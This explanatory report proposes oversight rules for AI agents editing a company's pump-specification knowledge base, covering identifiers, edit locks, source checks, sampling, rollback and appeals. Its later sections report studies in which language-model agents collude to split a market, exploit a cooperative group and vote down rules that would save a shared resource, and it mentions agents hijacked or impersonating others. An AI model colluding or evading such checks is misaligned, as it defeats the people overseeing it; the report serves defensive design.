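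Even an agent that remembers may have little to lose. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), a study of markets, argues that reputation may not restrain an agent whose controller can easily abandon the agent's identity and create another. The company can prevent this by issuing identities itself and keeping a record for each operator that continues when the operator replaces an agent.

### Seven rules for the knowledge base

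The company could adapt these rules from Wikipedia's defenses.

| Rule | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent has its own identity and a named operator | Nobody knows who can fix a faulty agent | Keeping a register up to date |
| The software keeps every version and can undo edits in bulk | One fault damages thousands of pages | Storage, and the risk of erasing good later edits |
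| Only one agent at a time can edit a page, and each operator's agents can make at most 1,500 edits a day | Agents overwrite each other or get stuck in a loop | Urgent corrections may have to wait |
| Each agent has one narrow, approved task | A misunderstood instruction leads to changes on unrelated pages | Agents leave errors that they could have fixed |
| Every changed fact needs a source that the agents can't edit | False statements that read well | Computing time, and the loss of facts nobody has written down |
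| People check 200 random edits a day | Faults that the automatic checks miss | About 17 hours of work a day, at five minutes an edit |
| Employees can appeal a decision to someone who wasn't involved in it | Checks reject good edits or accept bad ones | Staff time |

If the agent that changed the pressure was only supposed to repair links, the software could reject any edit that changes a number. If its task was to update specifications, the change would have to match the pump's test report. Random checks are a poor defense against this error because each edit has only a 1% chance of being checked.

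### Identifiers for agents

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an identifier for each "instance" of an AI system, roughly one running copy with its own history. Two copies of a model can behave differently because they have different instructions or because an attacker has hijacked one of them. The identifier would link to information such as safety certifications and past incidents. If an agent starts other agents, their identifiers would link back to its own. If an agent at the pump company started ten helpers, they would then count toward the same operator's limit as that agent.

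*AICID* (2026) describes a working prototype that keeps records of AI systems that contribute to scientific papers. Each record includes the agent's name and type, underlying model and version, and human operator. If a model update caused the pressure error, the pump company could use the version listed in records like these to find every other agent that had received the update.

The company's identifiers have to work only on its own systems. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) calls these local identifiers, and calls those that work anywhere on the internet global. Even inside a company, one agent might present another's identifier as its own, so the software should verify identifiers cryptographically. Chan and colleagues' 2024 paper recommends only limited experiments with identifiers for now, partly because of the risks to privacy and security.

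Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose a wider set of systems outside the agents. They compare training an agent to training a driver, and this infrastructure to traffic lights and roundabouts. In their example of a company run by agents, human managers review the agents' work, at least one person answers for each agent, and the company can undo mistakes such as a wrong change to someone's pay. Reviewing work and undoing mistakes are useful even if no other organization does the same, so the pump company could start there. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes similar measures for markets of agents, including identifiers tied to legal owners, logs that nobody can alter and automatic halts. Most of these ideas are still proposals, with little evidence of how well they would work at scale.

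### When agents want the same page

Limits on editing a page need to take effect before the edit. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) simulated between 2 and 32 agents rewriting one file at the same time. The number of conflicts was always one less than the number of agents. Warning the agents about each other made no difference, because the warnings arrived after the edits. A planner that scheduled the work in advance prevented every conflict. The scenarios were scripted, so results with real agents may be less uniform.

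Agents that write software already overlap a lot. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study of 33,596 changes proposed by coding agents, 79.4% of which were open at the same time as another agent's proposal. In a separate sample of overlapping pairs, 19.8% of pairs by the same kind of agent conflicted, compared with 41.7% of pairs by different kinds. This doesn't prove that mixing agents causes conflicts, because the sample wasn't representative and the difference was not statistically clear when comparing pairs within the same projects.

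In *Before the Pull Request*, Sarkar (2026) tested a shared, signed log of how coding agents claimed and divided up work. The agents could add to the log but not rewrite it. The share of work that repeated another agent's task fell from 78% to 0%, and useful output more than tripled. The log also showed failures that the record of finished changes did not, such as agents stuck waiting for work that others had locked. The pump company should therefore make its page locks expire, in case an agent crashes while holding one.

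### Sources, samples and appeals

An agent can follow every rule about conduct, such as using its own account, staying within its limits and writing a polite summary, and still enter a false pressure limit. *From Edit Wars to Agent Consensus* (2026), a review of 160 papers on online platforms and groups of agents, concludes that rules about conduct can't keep false statements from piling up unless someone also checks the statements against outside evidence.

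A simple script can find some source errors, such as links to missing pages and badly formed references. *Retrieval as Reasoning* (2026) reports that in several wikis written by language models, links to missing pages made up between 29% and 64% of the errors that its system detected, and badly formed references made up another 19% to 29%. A well-formed link to the wrong test report needs a closer check.

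The sources also need to be documents the agents can't edit, or the agents may end up citing each other. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) shows how quickly facts can get lost when models work from each other's text. The researchers had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and after each rewrite they tested whether it could still answer factual questions about the original. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Today's models would probably do better, but the pump company can avoid most of this problem by having agents go back to the test report each time they rewrite a page.

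Random checks are much better at finding faults that many agents share than faults in a single agent. If one agent goes wrong, there is only about an 18% chance that any of its 20 daily edits will be among the 200 checked. But if a model update makes 3% of all the agents' edits bad, the first day's sample should contain about six bad edits. Hammond and colleagues recommend introducing updates gradually. The company could update one operator's 50 agents first and use half of its checks on their 1,000 edits. If 3% of those were bad, reviewers would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one on the first day.

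The checks will make mistakes too. Suppose engineers have strengthened the pump to run at 16 bar, but the new test report isn't in the database yet. The source check would reject a correct edit, and an engineer could appeal. Under Johnson's rules, reviewers who weren't involved in the original decision hear the dispute, and each agent can file only a limited number of disputes in a given period. An agent that seems broken rather than malicious goes into temporary quarantine, where its edits wait for review and its errors don't count toward a ban. The pump company could treat every faulty agent this way at first, since it usually won't know why the agent failed.

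### When undoing fails

If the company catches the wrong pressure on Monday, before anyone has used the page, restoring the old number fixes the problem. By Wednesday, someone may have used the wrong number, so restoring the old one may not be enough.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for undoing an action exactly. There must be a full record of the earlier state. Whoever undoes the action must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. The pump company's page history meets the first two conditions for the company's own pages, but the third fails if an employee has read the new limit to a customer over the phone.

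Waghmare and Sufi also rated 536 software tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that do more than read data, they rated 31 as exactly reversible and put 115 in the least reversible class. These ratings are drafts. One of the two researchers later reviewed a sample of 148 with AI help, agreed with only 75, and moved most of the others to a less reversible class.

Restoring an old version can also destroy someone else's work. If another agent added maintenance instructions to the page on Tuesday, restoring Sunday's version would delete them. In tests on small text files, Waghmare and Sufi found that a program could keep later edits by merging them with the old version if the two sets of changes were in separate paragraphs. Where they overlapped, the program left the decision to someone else. Undoing one change at a time is easier if the history records each action separately, as in *Beyond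 Memory* (2026), a design for a wiki that people share with several kinds of agents.

By Wednesday, other agents may also have copied the limit into thirty more pages. Undoing every edit by the first agent would leave those copies in place. To find them, the company needs a record of which pages each agent read before making an edit. Few systems seem to have one. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, calls rollback the rarest capability it looked for, and says most systems can't trace which decisions depended on a bad record. Logging what agents read as well as what they edit takes more storage, but it would also show the company which agents to correct. If the company logged employees' reading too, it would know which people to warn.

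The agents' records also need care. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that an agent's context, the text it is working from, can always be cut back to an earlier point, but its changes to the outside world can be undone only in part. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) found that deleting a mistake from an agent's context and letting it continue can do harm.

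The researchers saved 319 situations in which an agent had entered a wrong value, and had another model take over from each. When they rewrote the record to show the agent entering the right value, but left the wrong one in place, the new model got 44% of the next few values right, compared with 50% with the original record. A truthful note about the error raised the share to 66%, compared with 51% with an uninformative note. After undoing the pump edit, the company should therefore tell its agents that the page gave a limit of 16 bar from Monday to Wednesday, that the correct limit is 6 bar, and that some copies may still be wrong.

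People can also become careless when mistakes are easy to undo. Chan and colleagues (2025) warn that developers and users may monitor their agents less if somebody else will reverse the mistakes. For pages where a mistake could injure someone, the company should hold each edit until a person approves it. If 1% of edits affect such pages, that adds 200 checks a day and doubles the reviewers' work.

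### Do the rules depend on human motives?

One objection to borrowing from Wikipedia is that its norms work because people want to belong, enjoy being useful and dislike being embarrassed in front of colleagues. Groups of agents can appear to follow norms without these motives. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) argues that a norm depends on what members expect of each other, which studies of language models have mostly not measured. Agents that only happen to behave alike might stop doing so when the company changes their model or the mix of agents.

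In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents shared a fishery and could write and vote on their own rules. They proposed rules that would have saved the group, including some that removed members, but voted those rules down. *PAVE* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which agents chose between a group that punished free riders and one that didn't. GPT-4o agents joined the group with punishment and cooperated, but agents trained to reason joined the other group and exploited it. These results give some reason to worry, so the pump company shouldn't let its agents vote on their own limits.

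Enforcement can partly make up for the motives that agents lack. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language models run competing companies that decided how much of several products to make. The models could profit by dividing the products between them instead of competing. Each set of rules had 90 runs. Without any rules, severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs. A written ban in the models' instructions made no reliable difference. When a separate program watched the market and applied penalties announced in advance, severe collusion fell to 5.6%. But these agents were pursuing profit, which penalties could reduce. An agent that repairs links may have no comparable goal, so the pump company should rely on restrictions that work whatever the agent's goal.

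Johnson tested some of the proposed rules in a simulation with 100 agents, of which 40 were honest and the rest were lazy, malicious, broken or otherwise unreliable. With no review, 51% of the accepted entries were good. The share was 69% when one agent made every decision, 79% under majority voting and 83% under the proposed rules. Hiding the votes until everyone had voted helped the most, and without it the share fell from 83% to 74%. The pump company could easily do the same by not letting reviewers see each other's verdicts. But the simulated agents were simple programs with fixed habits, and none of them broke the rules often enough to trigger the sanctions, so the simulation didn't test whether sanctions work.

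The company's rules still depend on human motives in one place, because they rely on operators to fix their agents. If every error counts against an operator, some operators will be tempted to hide errors. The company could count an error less heavily when the operator reports it before anyone else does.

Another objection is that these rules cost too much, since two full-time reviewers, a register, source checks and detailed logs may use up much of what the agents save. But unlike Wikipedia, the company can decide how many editors it has. A pump's specifications don't change often, so the knowledge base may not need 20,000 edits a day. If 100 agents made 2,000 edits a day, the same two reviewers could check 10% of the edits instead of 1%.
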